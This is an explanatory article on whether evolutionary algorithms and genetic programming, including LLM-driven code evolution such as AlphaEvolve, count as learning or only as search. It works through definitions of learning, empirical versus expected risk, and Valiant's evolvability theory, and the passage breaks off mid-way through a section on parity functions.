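# Do evolutionary algorithms and genetic programming learn, or do they only search?

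## How evolutionary algorithms and genetic programming work

An evolutionary algorithm solves problems by trial and error. It keeps a set of candidate solutions, gives each a numerical score, and makes new candidates by altering and combining those that scored well. Engineers use these algorithms when they can measure how good an answer is but cannot work one out from first principles. In genetic programming, a branch of the field, the candidates are computer programs or formulas. In its newest form, a large language model writes the new programs. The best-known system of this kind, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, has been on general sale since July 2026.

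Specialists disagree on what to call the process, even when the underlying loop is the same. Altenberg (2016) describes these methods as "fundamentally search algorithms" in the encyclopedia entry *Evolutionary Computation*. In *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of that system's first year, Google DeepMind expects the next breakthroughs to come from "algorithms that can learn, evolve and optimize themselves".

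### The evolutionary loop

Before a run, the designer chooses what form a candidate takes. This choice determines the search space, the set of all candidates the algorithm could in principle produce. The designer also writes a fitness function, the rule that scores each candidate. The code, simulator or test suite that computes the score is called the evaluator.

In Altenberg's smaller example, the task is to find the highest point of a function f(x, y) over a rectangle, so the search space is the rectangle and the fitness function is f itself. In the larger one, the task is to evolve a neural network. The search space is every possible arrangement of connections and weights, and the fitness function measures how closely the network's outputs match the desired ones. "Fitness" here means only the score, whereas in population genetics it means the expected number of offspring.

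The run then goes through these steps:

1. The algorithm fills the population, the set of candidates it holds at one time, with random draws from the search space.
2. The evaluator scores every candidate.
3. Selection picks the candidates that will serve as parents. In tournament selection the algorithm draws a few candidates at random and takes the best of them. In fitness-proportionate selection each candidate's chance rises in proportion to its score.
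4. Mutation makes a random change to a parent, for example by flipping one bit or replacing one piece of a formula.
5. Crossover builds a new candidate from parts of two parents.
6. Replacement settles which candidates form the next population. Some algorithms keep only the new ones, and others let parents and offspring compete for the places.
7. The run stops when a candidate reaches a target score or the budget runs out. Otherwise the algorithm goes back to step 2.

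Selection in most versions is partly random, so a poor candidate may become a parent and the best one may not. This lets the population pass through mediocre candidates on the way to good ones, where a procedure that accepted only improvements might get stuck. The smallest version of the loop, called a (1+1) algorithm, holds one candidate, makes one mutant of it, and keeps whichever scores better.

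Information about the problem enters the loop only through the designer's choice of what a candidate can look like and through the score. In the classical algorithms, mutation and crossover change candidates at random, without regard to what the candidates mean.

### Genetic algorithms, evolution strategies and genetic programming

Alan Turing proposed "genetical or evolutionary search" in 1948, according to the timeline in *Evolutionary Computing* (2014), a set of lecture slides adapted from a standard textbook. Several groups then developed the idea independently, with little contact until the early 1990s.

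John Holland established genetic algorithms in a 1975 book. The classical version represents each candidate as a fixed-length string of zeros and ones. It relies mainly on crossover, and mutation flips bits with a very small probability. Problems with continuous quantities need an encoding that translates sections of the string into numbers.

Evolution strategies come from Ingo Rechenberg (1964) and Hans-Paul Schwefel (1965), who wanted to solve difficult engineering problems, many of them experimental. A candidate is a list of real numbers, and mutation adds random noise from a bell curve to each of them:

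x′ᵢ = xᵢ + σ · Nᵢ(0, 1)

Here Nᵢ(0, 1) is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution, and σ sets the typical step size. Many versions store σ inside the candidate and mutate it too, so the step size adapts during the run.

In genetic programming, a candidate is an executable program, usually a tree with operations such as + and × at the branching points and variables and constants at the leaves. Crossover swaps a subtree of one program for a subtree of another, so programs can grow or shrink during a run. Altenberg credits John Koza (1990) with founding the field, while *A Quick Presentation of Evolutionary Computation* credits Cramer (1985) and names Koza as the later developer.

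Some of the founders wanted to produce something like learning, rather than just build optimisers. Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997), in *Evolutionary Computation*, a survey of the field, recall that Holland offered genetic algorithms as a general model of adaptive processes. A fourth tradition, Lawrence Fogel's evolutionary programming, began as an attempt to create artificial intelligence by evolving simple machines that predict the next symbol in a sequence. By 1997, they observed, optimisation was by far the largest use of all these methods. The methods became known as search tools because of that use.

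### A worked example

Suppose the designer wants a program that computes x² + x + 1, and the evaluator has only the correct values at three points: 1 at x = −1, 1 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 1. The fitness function adds up the absolute errors at those points, so a lower score is better and zero is perfect. The population contains x + 1 and x·x + 1.

| Formula | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
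| Target: x² + x + 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Parent: x + 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Parent: x·x + 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Offspring: x·x + (x + 1) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The parents have equal scores, but x + 1 lacks the x·x term and x·x + 1 lacks the x term. Crossover replaces the constant 1 in x·x + 1 with the whole of x + 1. The offspring is x·x + (x + 1), which is the target, so the run stops.

The crossover step was not directed toward this result. One parent tree has three nodes and the other has five, so there are fifteen possible pairs of cut points, four of which produce the target. The rest give copies of the parents or formulas such as x + 2 and 2x. Selection had already favoured these two parents over weaker candidates, such as the constant 2 (error 3) or the bare variable x (error 5).

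*Example of a Run of Genetic Programming*, a tutorial from the company Genetic Programming Inc., uses the same target and starts from the same four formulas. It measures error as the area between each candidate's curve and the target's curve from −1 to 1. By this measure, x + 1 has an error of 0.67 and x² + 1 has an error of 1.0, although the two tie when error is measured at only three points. One mutation replaces the constant 2 with x divided by x, which lowers that candidate's error from about 1.7 to 1.0. Crossover then replaces one x in x·x + 1 with x + 1, giving (x + 1)·x + 1, which equals the target.

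According to the tutorial, real runs typically use populations of thousands or millions of programs. In each generation, the algorithm applies crossover to about 90% of the programs, copies about 8% unchanged and mutates about 1%.

A formula can have a perfect score and still differ from the target at points that were not scored. For example, x³ + x² + 1 also gives 1, 1 and 3 at the three points, so its error is zero, but at x = 2 it gives 13 and the target gives 7.

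### Code evolution and AlphaEvolve

Code evolution keeps the evolutionary loop but uses a large language model for mutation and crossover. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical operators as working on code "without knowledge of what it computes". A language model reads the parent programs and their scores, then writes a variant that usually runs and often makes sense.

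Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), describes a system with four parts. A database stores programs with their scores. A prompt sampler picks some of those programs and builds a prompt around them. Gemini models, a fast one for breadth and a stronger one for depth, respond with changes to the code. Evaluators run and score the new programs, and good ones go back into the database, where they can be used in later prompts. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a version in which only correct, top-ranked programs return to the database.

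If the database kept only the highest-scoring programs, it would soon fill with near-copies of one program. AlphaEvolve can use two older techniques to prevent this. An island model splits the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange good candidates. MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells by features such as length or complexity and keeps the best program in each cell, so a short program can stay in the database without outscoring a long one.

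In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. They explain why searching among programs can work better than searching directly among the objects one wants. For example, to find a graph with 50 vertices, no triangles, no cycles of length four and as many edges as possible, ordinary local search adds and removes single edges, while code evolution changes a program that generates the graph. Many of the best mathematical objects have short descriptions as code and most of the messy near-misses do not, so the search favours simple, regular structures.

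For most of the problems they went a step further and used what they call search mode, in which each candidate is itself a search program. The program has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to look for a good construction, and its score is the quality of the best one it finds. One slow call to the language model can then lead to millions of quick trials. In generalizer mode, which is harder, the evaluator scores a program over a range of problem sizes n, in the hope of finding a construction that works for every n. Georgiev and colleagues call AlphaEvolve "a sophisticated search algorithm" at its core, but a list of good answers for particular sizes would not meet the aim of generalizer mode.

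AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, evolved a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines and used millions of samples from a language model. AlphaEvolve works on whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language, and needs thousands of samples. Its early results included a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, which improved on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm. Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems, and it matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in 20%.

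### Where these systems stand in late 2026

AlphaEvolve is now a commercial product. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explain in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* that a customer must supply a seed program and an evaluator that compiles, tests and scores the variants. They report that the payments company Klarna explored nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks and doubled the throughput of one of its largest training pipelines. Inside Google, a scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. These are the companies' own success stories, without a count of failed projects.

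The customer still has to write the evaluator, which can be the hard part. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve on mathematics, found experts spending many months on the constraints and scores that would steer it towards valid solutions. A fitness function can be quick to draft and still take a long time to fix once the search starts using it.

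OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve are open-source systems that follow the same design. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Some researchers have simplified the design. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) set ten new records for packing circles, at a cost of $28, with one call to a language model per round and no database of programs. Its method kept only the best program from round to round, much like the old (1+1) algorithm.

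Other groups use a much more elaborate step to write new candidates. In AgenticEvolve, a persistent language-model agent runs each island. Between official evaluations, it can write and run its own experiments on the current program, for instance by generating test cases and measuring what the program does on them. Peng and colleagues compared this with an otherwise identical system that could not experiment. On two tasks, packing items into bins and scheduling jobs in a workshop, the experimenting agents produced better programs with all three language models tried, and also beat OpenEvolve. Darwin, the system in *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (2026), uses an entire coding-agent session as its variation operator and replaces the fixed selection rule with further agents that choose the direction of the search. A few systems have dropped the external search controller and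 let one agent decide what to evaluate.

The language model had already learned a great deal about programming before the run began. When it writes the variants, a good result is therefore weak evidence of what variation and selection can do by themselves, and the evidence is weaker still when the model also tests the variants and chooses among them. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* that a higher score may come from a new algorithm, retuned constants, ideas already in the model, or overfitting to the evaluator, and that the score alone does not show which.

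### Three claims in one question

Critics often dismiss evolutionary methods by claiming that they do not learn, that they are only an efficient way to search, and that what they find is weaknesses in a badly written score. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Some claim that these methods do not learn. Whether that is true depends partly on what "learn" means and partly on whether the results work on cases not used in the scoring.

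Another claim is that evolutionary algorithms search efficiently, but critics who favour other kinds of machine learning say they search inefficiently. The textbook section *Evolutionary Algorithms* on artint.info compares them with methods that learn from each action as it happens, and concludes that evolutionary algorithms use experience "very wastefully". They judge a player's whole strategy by the result only after a game is over, without working out which move was the mistake. One very small game, with 250 states and four possible moves, has about 10¹⁵⁰ strategies.

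The remaining claim is that evolutionary algorithms and genetic programming succeed by exploiting flawed fitness functions. A fitness function is meant to measure the designer's goal, and an exploit is a candidate that scores highly without achieving that goal.

Each of these can be true or false regardless of the others. In the worked example, the run ended on exactly the formula the designer wanted, so it did not exploit the score, whether or not the process counts as learning. If it had ended on x³ + x² + 1, the score would have been just as good and the search just as quick, but the formula would have been wrong at x = 2. A slow, wasteful search can still find a program that works on every new case, and a system that learns by anyone's definition can learn to exploit its score.

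## What separates learning from search and optimisation

Search, optimisation and learning are three kinds of problem, and an evolutionary algorithm can work on any of them by mutating and selecting candidates. Whether it learns depends on what the score measures and on whether the result also has to work on cases that were not used to compute the score.

### Search and optimisation

A search problem consists of a search space and a test for whether a candidate is a solution. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey written in 1960, Minsky points out that such problems are in one sense trivial, because a program can try every candidate until one passes. In practice this takes far too long. Minsky estimates that a complete search would involve about 10⁴⁰ move choices for checkers and 10¹²⁰ for chess.

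An optimisation problem has a function f in place of the test, and f gives each candidate a number. The solution is a candidate x* that no other candidate beats:

f(x*) ≥ f(x) for every x in the search space

If f measures an error or a cost, the inequality is reversed. The function is known in the sense that the algorithm can obtain f(x) for any candidate it produces, whether from a formula or a simulator. Once the designer specifies a score that is good enough, the optimisation problem becomes a search problem.

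Minsky also observes that being able to tell which of two candidates is better does not by itself improve on trying every candidate. The algorithm also needs a way to produce new candidates that resemble the good ones, and similar candidates must tend to have similar scores. In an evolutionary algorithm, mutation and crossover produce the new candidates. If every small change to a program raised or lowered its score at random, selecting good parents would not help.

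### Definitions of learning

KDnuggets' *A Concise Explanation of Learning Algorithms with the Mitchell Paradigm* (2018) traces a much-quoted definition of learning to Tom Mitchell's 1997 book *Machine Learning*. Under this definition, a program learns from experience E if its performance on a class of tasks T, as measured by P, improves with more of E. The definition allows any mechanism, including variation and selection.

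The definition leaves the choice of task (T), performance measure (P) and experience (E) open, and whether a program counts as learning can depend on that choice. Suppose a program draws candidates blindly and remembers the best one so far. If the task is to have a good candidate ready, more draws can only improve performance. But if the task is to produce a good new candidate, performance never improves, because the thousandth draw is no better on average than the first.

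In *Why Should Machines Learn?* (1983), Herbert Simon defined learning as an adaptive change in the system itself that lets it do the same task, or others from the same population of tasks, "more efficiently and more effectively the next time" (quoted in Doyle's *On Rationality and Learning*, 1988). Because it includes other tasks, the definition extends to cases the system has not met.

Scott (1983), in *Learning*, objected that defining learning as improved performance is both too broad and too narrow. Putting a new blade in a razor improves the next shave, but nobody would call it learning. A reader who finds out that Scott was born on a Tuesday has learned something, but will probably never do anything better as a result. Scott proposed that learning is any process in which a system builds a retrievable and interpretable record of its past interactions with the world, whether or not its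 performance improves.

The razor is the more awkward example for evolutionary algorithms, because selection also replaces a worse item with a better one. The difference is how the better item is chosen. A person learns about blades by trying six brands and then continuing to buy the one that shaved best, not by simply picking up any new blade.

Minsky declined to define learning precisely, but held that it makes search more efficient by using earlier experience to direct the search. New situations rarely repeat old ones exactly, so Minsky concluded that useful learning must also involve generalisation. If we combine this with Mitchell's and Simon's definitions, learning means using experience to improve performance on unseen cases.

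### Expected and empirical risk

Statistical theory gives "cases not yet seen" an exact meaning. Suppose some source produces inputs x with correct answers y, each pair with a certain probability. A loss L measures how wrong a candidate h is on one case. The expected risk is the average loss over everything the source could produce:

R(h) = E[L(h(x), y)]

The empirical risk is the average over the m cases the designer actually has:

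R̂(h) = (1/m) · [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

*Optimization for Training Deep Models*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning*, uses these two quantities to separate learning from pure optimisation. Minimising R would be an ordinary optimisation problem if the designer knew the source's probabilities, but it is a machine-learning problem when the designer has only a sample. In pure optimisation, lowering the cost function is the whole goal, whereas in machine learning the designer lowers one function in the hope of lowering another. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use "training" for reducing the empirical risk and "learning" for reducing the expected risk, and they treat learning and generalisation as synonyms.

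The expected risk and the empirical risk can be lowest at different points. Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning* plots an invented example in which the expected risk is lowest near x = 1.1 and the empirical risk near x = 1.0. An algorithm that found the exact minimum of the empirical risk in this example would not minimise the expected risk.

In the earlier worked example, the fitness function was three times the empirical risk, and the target x² + x + 1 shared its perfect score with a rival, x³ + x² + 1. The two differ by x³ − x, which equals zero at all three scored points. Adding any multiple of that difference therefore produces another perfect formula:

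x² + x + 1 + c·(x³ − x)

At x = 2 this comes to 7 + 6c, which is 7 for the target (c = 0), 13 for the rival (c = 1) and 6,007 for c = 1,000. All of these formulas have zero error on the scored cases. Each therefore solves a pure optimiser's problem completely, and the optimiser has no basis for ranking one above another.

More data can break the tie. A fourth case at x = 2 rules out every formula in this family except the target. The designer can also break the tie in advance by excluding powers above x², so that the three points fix the formula. A preference for short programs would also select the target, which fits in a tree of seven nodes, x·(x + 1) + 1, while the rival needs nine, x·x·(x + 1) + 1. But any such preference is an assumption about the source of the data. If the designer had wanted the cubic, it would have selected the wrong formula, with the same perfect score on the same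 three cases.

### Five hard cases

Whether an evolutionary algorithm learns can depend on whether the learner is the candidate, the population or the whole procedure, including its rules for variation and selection.

Designing a lens by simulation is an example of optimisation. The evaluator traces rays through each candidate lens and computes how sharp the image is. The score is based on the laws of optics rather than on data, and if the simulation is exact, the score covers everything the designer wants. No single candidate learns, because a lens does not change while the evaluator tests it. The population does accumulate better shapes, whose offspring may be better than random lenses, so there is some reason to say that the population has learned about lenses. But there are no unseen cases on which it could turn out to be wrong.

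A small change to the evaluator creates unseen cases. Suppose the factory makes every lens slightly differently, and the evaluator tests each design with fifty randomly chosen manufacturing errors. The score is now an average over a sample, so a design could suit those fifty errors and do worse with the errors the factory later makes.

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as spam and legitimate email. When one is evolved, there are unseen cases from the start. If the evaluator scores each classifier on 1,000 labelled emails, the fitness function is an empirical risk, and we can test whether anything was learned by running the classifier on tomorrow's emails. Each classifier is a fixed rule that always gives the same answer to the same email. The rule is what has been learned, and the learner is the procedure that takes in labelled emails and returns the rule.

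Information builds up in the population during the run. The textbook section on artint.info describes how, in a game, a strategy that contains a bad move never corrects it, but strategies with that move tend to die out. A candidate can itself be a learner if, for example, it is a neural network that adjusts its weights while the evaluator tests it. There are then two processes to judge, one inside the other.

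Random sampling of classifiers is a harder case, because it can give good results without making progress. One version, called Guess and Check, draws all the weights of a neural network at random, checks whether the network fits every training example, and draws new weights if it does not. Each draw is made "without considering the training set" (*Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, 2025). This is slow. According to *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), a random function fits n binary labels with probability 1/2ⁿ, so at those odds 20 examples would take about a million draws.

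Randomly drawn networks that fit the data can still generalise. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) shows that most of them do well on new cases under certain conditions, one of which is that a narrow network could have produced the labels. Experiments on larger problems disagree about how Guess and Check compares with ordinary training. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) reports that one group found it about as good, while another found it worse, especially for wide networks.

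Alexander and colleagues then studied a simplified setting, in which a product of weight matrices has to reconstruct a hidden matrix from a few measurements. They proved that Guess and Check generalises less well as the network gets wider, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data, but that it approaches perfect generalisation as the network gets deeper. The two theorems have somewhat different technical conditions, but the contrast held in experiments, and gradient descent did well throughout.

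So Guess and Check learns if experience means training examples and the learner is the whole procedure. The examples determine which draws are rejected, and the choice of network determines which are likely to pass. The procedure does not learn if experience means the number of draws, because a failed draw has no effect on the next one.

A final held-out test can show whether the chosen classifier generalises, provided that nobody used the test to choose it. If 1,000 classifiers answer yes or no by tossing a coin, and each is tested on ten held-out cases, the chance that at least one gets all ten right is about 62%. A designer who picks that one has used the held-out cases to choose it, so its perfect score is no evidence that it generalises.

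A lookup table, nearly the opposite of random sampling, retains everything and generalises to nothing. In the worked example, it would store the answers 1, 1 and 3, giving it an empirical risk of zero, but it would have no entry for x = 2. Triantafillou and colleagues give two measures that quantify this defect. An example's memorisation score is how much including it in the training data raises the chance of answering it correctly. Cross-influence is how much including it raises the chance of answering a different example correctly. If a missing entry counts as a wrong answer, a table has a memorisation score of 1 for every entry and a cross-influence of 0 for every pair.

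Whether the table counts as learning depends on the definition. It meets Scott's because it is a retrievable record, and Simon's whenever the same question comes up again. Doyle thinks rote memorisation is usually not learning, because most experiences, such as the shape of the 20,000th leaf one sees, are not worth storing. A table that answers only old questions also fails any definition that requires success on new ones.

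If an evolutionary run stores the score of every candidate it has tested in a table, it never has to test the same one twice. This saves computation, but the table contains no information about untested candidates. Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* distinguishes systems that only become more efficient, as this one does, from systems whose knowledge changes.

The last case is gradient descent on a training loss, the standard way to train a neural network. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. One network lasts through the whole run, and its weights retain the effects of earlier examples, so there is more reason to call it the learner than any fixed candidate in an evolutionary run. But the same method could also adjust the curves of the lens, which is a pure optimisation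 problem.

According to *Optimization for Training Deep Models*, designers who want a network to learn often replace the loss they care about with a smoother substitute. They also commonly stop when the error on a separate set of validation cases begins to rise, even if the training loss is still falling steeply, whereas a pure optimiser would continue. Learning and optimisation coincide if every example is fresh and the algorithm uses it only once, because each step then follows, on average, the slope of the expected risk. This stops being true once the algorithm reuses examples.

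Performance on held-out cases can also improve without a change in the training score. Triantafillou and colleagues cite research on "grokking", in which a network fits its training data perfectly but does badly on held-out cases, and starts to do well on them only after much more training. It makes no classification errors on the training data either before or after the improvement.

### The argument that optimisation is not enough

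*Optimisation Is Not What You Need* (Ibias, 2025) argues that methods which minimise a loss cannot produce what the paper calls artificial cognition. The argument covers any system that tunes weights to reduce a loss, including evolved neural networks as well as those trained by gradient descent. Ibias describes these systems as learning, but claims that they unavoidably have two defects.

One defect is catastrophic forgetting, the abrupt loss of earlier knowledge when a model learns something new. Ibias begins with a theorem about two sets of weights that solve two different problems. According to the theorem, the two sets can agree on the training cases of both problems only if the weights are identical. Training on a new task changes the weights, so the theorem implies that the answers to the old task must change as well. Ibias gives a similar proof for the other defect, overfitting. In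 that proof, new cases pose a slightly different problem from the training cases, so weights that solve one cannot solve the other.

Models with different weights can give the same answers. If the weights are the coefficients of a formula, for example, x² + x + 1 and x³ + x² + 1 have different weights but agree at −1, 0 and 1. The same is true of neural networks. Dive into Deep Learning sets an exercise in which the reader shows that a network with one hidden layer of d units has at least d! solutions that behave identically. With ten hidden units, that is more than 3.6 million.

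A model can learn something new without forgetting what it learned earlier. Suppose a model of the form a + bx + cx² has been trained on x = −1 and x = 0, where the right answer is 1, and fits both with the constant 1. It then has to fit x = 1, where the right answer is 3. The formula x² + x + 1 fits the new case and still gives 1 for both old ones, even though two of the weights have changed. It also gives the right answer at x = 2, which was in neither round of training, so overfitting is not inevitable either.

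Ibias is right that forgetting is a serious problem in practice. Plain gradient descent on the new case alone, starting from the constant 1, raises a, b and c by two-thirds each. The model then gives 3 at x = 1, but its outputs at −1 and 0 rise from 1 to about 1.67. Whether an optimiser forgets depends on which of the many solutions to the new case it reaches, and the loss on that case does not determine which one it reaches.

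The paper also tests an alternative called Unsupervised Cognition, which stores representations of its inputs and builds abstractions on top of them. After training on a breast cancer dataset, it scored 95.32% on test cases, and that score did not change after it was trained on a diabetes dataset. When the order was reversed, its 69.70% score on diabetes did not change either. These results show that one system avoided forgetting on two small datasets, but not that optimisation caused forgetting in other systems. Ibias calls the experiment limited in scope.

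Most machine learning optimises a score on a sample, which is a stronger objection to the idea that optimising and learning are opposites. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a general framework in which every learning task, whether from labelled examples, unlabelled data or rewards, involves minimising or maximising an objective over a set of possible functions. If optimisation ruled out learning, almost nothing in the field would count as learning. Search does not rule it out either. Doyle cites Mitchell's 1982 view that generalisation is itself a search that produces the right generalisation.

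That reply defends evolutionary algorithms against the charge that they cannot learn because they search, but it does not show that any particular run has learned. *Take Goodhart Seriously* uses the term "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" for the belief that the optimiser's output also solves the problem for the whole population of cases. The rival formula violates this assumption because it scores perfectly on the sample but fails on some cases outside it.

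### Three tests for learning

The definitions lead to three tests for an evolutionary run, each of which needs a different comparison.

1. Does performance improve with experience? This is Mitchell's requirement. The tester has to fix the task, the performance measure and what counts as experience, and then compare results after more and less of it. The test is weak by itself, because even blind sampling passes if the program keeps its best candidate.
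2. Does the result generalise to unseen cases? The tester measures it on held-out cases that had no influence on selection. Valiant's model, a mathematical theory of learning from examples, adds limits on how much data and computation the learner may use.
3. Does the run retain information that makes later search better? The tester lets one search continue with its population or other memory, restarts another without it, and gives both the same budget. The first should produce better new candidates. It passes more convincingly if the memory also helps on a related problem, since the gain then goes beyond the one it was built on.

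The five cases give different patterns of results:

| Case | Improves with experience | Generalises to unseen cases | Retained information improves later search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved lens, exact simulation | Yes, in a successful run | There are none | Yes, if offspring beat fresh random designs |
| Evolved classifier | Yes, in a successful run | Held-out cases must decide | Yes, if offspring beat fresh random classifiers |
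| Random sampling of classifiers | Can improve with more examples, not with more draws | Sometimes | No |
| Lookup table | Yes, on repeated cases | No | Only by avoiding repeated work |
| Gradient descent on a training loss | Usually | Often, but not always | Yes, through the weights |

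## Theories that treat evolution as a kind of learning

Computer scientists and biologists have both built theories that treat evolution as a form of learning. The computer scientists ask which rules variation and selection can reach in a feasible time, a question relevant to the earlier test of generalisation. Biologists ask whether a lineage can become better at adapting because of what its ancestors went through, which relates to the test of retained information.

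### Valiant's model of evolvability

Valiant (2009) asks in *Evolvability* how complex biological mechanisms could arise without a series of very unlikely events. A purely random search would take exponential time, so the answer must depend on how much selection speeds up the search. To measure that speedup, Valiant treats evolution as a form of learning from examples in which the only feedback is each candidate's overall score.

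In the model, an organism has to respond to its conditions. A condition is a list of n variables, x₁ to xₙ, each either +1 or −1. For example, x₁ might record whether a cell is making a particular protein. The response is also +1 or −1. The target f gives the best response to every condition, and the candidate r is the rule the organism actually follows. A probability distribution D describes how often each condition occurs.

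The representation is the form that candidates take. One simple form is a conjunction such as "x₁ and x₄", which gives +1 only when both variables are +1. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ such conjunctions, from the empty one, which always gives +1, to the one that contains every variable.

A candidate's neighbourhood is the set of variants that mutation can produce from it in one generation. For conjunctions, mutation can add a variable, remove one or swap one for another, which gives at most about n² variants.

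The performance of a candidate is the expected product of its answer and the target's:

Perf(r) = E[f(x) · r(x)]

The product is +1 when the two agree and −1 when they disagree, so performance ranges from −1 to 1. If each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, performance equals 1 − 2R(r), where R is the expected risk from the previous section.

No organism meets every condition, so selection uses an estimate, the average product over s conditions drawn from D. A tolerance t separates real differences from sampling noise. A variant is beneficial if its estimate beats the parent's by at least t, and neutral if the two are within t of each other. If any variants are beneficial, selection picks one of them at random, with probability proportional to how often mutation produces it. Otherwise it picks a neutral variant in the same way. The parent counts as a neutral variant of itself, so there is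 always at least one variant to pick.

Valiant calls a class of targets evolvable over D if some representation and mutation procedure can reach every target in the class from any starting candidate. The final performance must exceed 1 − ε with probability greater than 1 − ε. The numbers of variants, sampled conditions and generations must stay below some polynomial in n and 1/ε. This limit rules out trying all 2ⁿ conjunctions, because for n = 100, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, while a polynomial such as n² is 10,000.

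### How a conjunction evolves

Suppose the target is "x₁ and x₂", and every combination of values is equally likely.

| Candidate | Agrees with the target on | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Always +1 | 1/4 of conditions | −0.5 |
| x₃ | 1/2 | 0 |
| x₁ | 3/4 | 0.5 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 3/4 | 0.5 |
| x₁ and x₂ and x₃ | 7/8 | 0.75 |
| x₁ and x₂ | All | 1 |

The shortest route from the empty rule adds x₁ and then x₂, and performance rises from −0.5 to 0.5 to 1. Adding x₃ would then lower performance to 0.75, because the longer rule is wrong whenever x₁ and x₂ are +1 and x₃ is −1.

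A run can also begin by adding an irrelevant variable and still reach the target through four beneficial mutations. The target is −1 on three-quarters of conditions, and x₃ is −1 on half of them, so replacing "always +1" with x₃ raises performance from −0.5 to 0. Adding x₁ raises it to 0.5, adding x₂ raises it to 0.75, and removing x₃ raises it to 1.

Valiant proved that monotone conjunctions (those without negated variables) are evolvable when all conditions are equally likely. In his proof, while the candidate conjunction lacks a variable in the target, some mutation that brings it in is beneficial. Once the candidate has all of the target's variables, the only beneficial mutations remove surplus ones.

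Very long candidates need neutral mutations. A conjunction of 20 variables gives +1 on about one condition in a million, so removing one variable changes its performance too little to detect. Valiant's procedure lets neutral mutations remove variables from such a candidate until it is short enough for selection to favor good changes over bad ones.

The number of generations grows only slightly faster than n, in proportion to n·log(n/ε). The number of conditions sampled in Valiant's proof grows much faster, in proportion to (n/ε)⁶, which is 10¹⁸ for n = 100 and ε = 0.1. A better analysis might require far fewer, but a polynomial bound can still be far too large to be practical.

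### What selection can learn from scores

Valiant's earlier theory of learning from examples, published in 1984, is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A PAC learner receives random conditions with the right answers and may do any feasible computation on them. Every evolvable class is PAC learnable, because a PAC learner can simulate the whole evolutionary run by computing each candidate's score from the labelled examples and applying the selection rule.

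The converse does not hold, because a score gives so little information. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, describes learners that never receive individual examples. With statistical queries, a learner asks how often some property occurs, such as x₃ being +1 while the right answer is −1, and gets an approximate reply. With correlational statistical queries, which are narrower, the learner submits a function h and receives only an estimate of its correlation with the target, E[h(x)·f(x)], accurate to within a tolerance τ. Performance in Valiant's model is this same correlation.

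Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that a class of functions is evolvable over a distribution if and only if an algorithm can learn it efficiently over that distribution using correlational queries. Any evolvable class can be learned this way because the algorithm can use queries to estimate the performance of the parent and each variant, sort the variants into beneficial and neutral, and carry out the selection step itself.

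The other direction is harder, because a learning algorithm's queries may be unrelated to improving its current candidate. Feldman first replaces each query with a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the correlation exceeds a threshold. Ten answers narrow a value between −1 and 1 to an interval about 0.002 wide.

The evolutionary algorithm then has to obtain each answer through selection. In outline, every candidate carries a record of the answers so far, and mutation produces a variant whose behaviour includes a small contribution from the function in question. If the correlation is high enough, that variant is beneficial and survives, with a "yes" in its record. Otherwise, a neutral variant with a "no" survives. Once the record is complete, mutation produces the rule that the learning algorithm would have output.

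The mutation procedure in this proof contains an entire learning algorithm, and selection's only role is to provide answers to that algorithm's queries. The theorem therefore shows how much a learner could find out from scores, but it does not guarantee that the random edits of classical genetic programming would find out as much.

If the distribution of conditions is fixed in advance, correlational queries are as powerful as general statistical ones. Any statistical query splits into a part that depends on the target, which can be found with correlational queries, and a part that depends only on the conditions, which needs no feedback from selection. Anything that can be learned from statistical queries over that distribution is therefore evolvable over it. This class is much larger than monotone conjunctions.

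The argument fails when one mutation procedure has to work for every distribution. *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* (Kanade, 2011) cites Feldman's result that, under this requirement, linear separators, which compare a weighted sum of variables with a threshold, are not even weakly evolvable. This means that evolution cannot guarantee a noticeable advantage over guessing.

### Why parity functions do not evolve

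A parity function gives +1 when an odd number of the variables in some subset S are +1, and −1 otherwise. The learner must find S.

This is easy with labelled examples. Write each +1 as 1 and each −1 as 0, and let sᵢ be 1 if xᵢ belongs to S. Every example then becomes an equation, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With three variables, suppose that the conditions 100, 110 and 011 all have the answer 1:

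- 100 gives s₁ = 1.
- 110 gives s₁ + s₂ = 1, so s₂ = 0.
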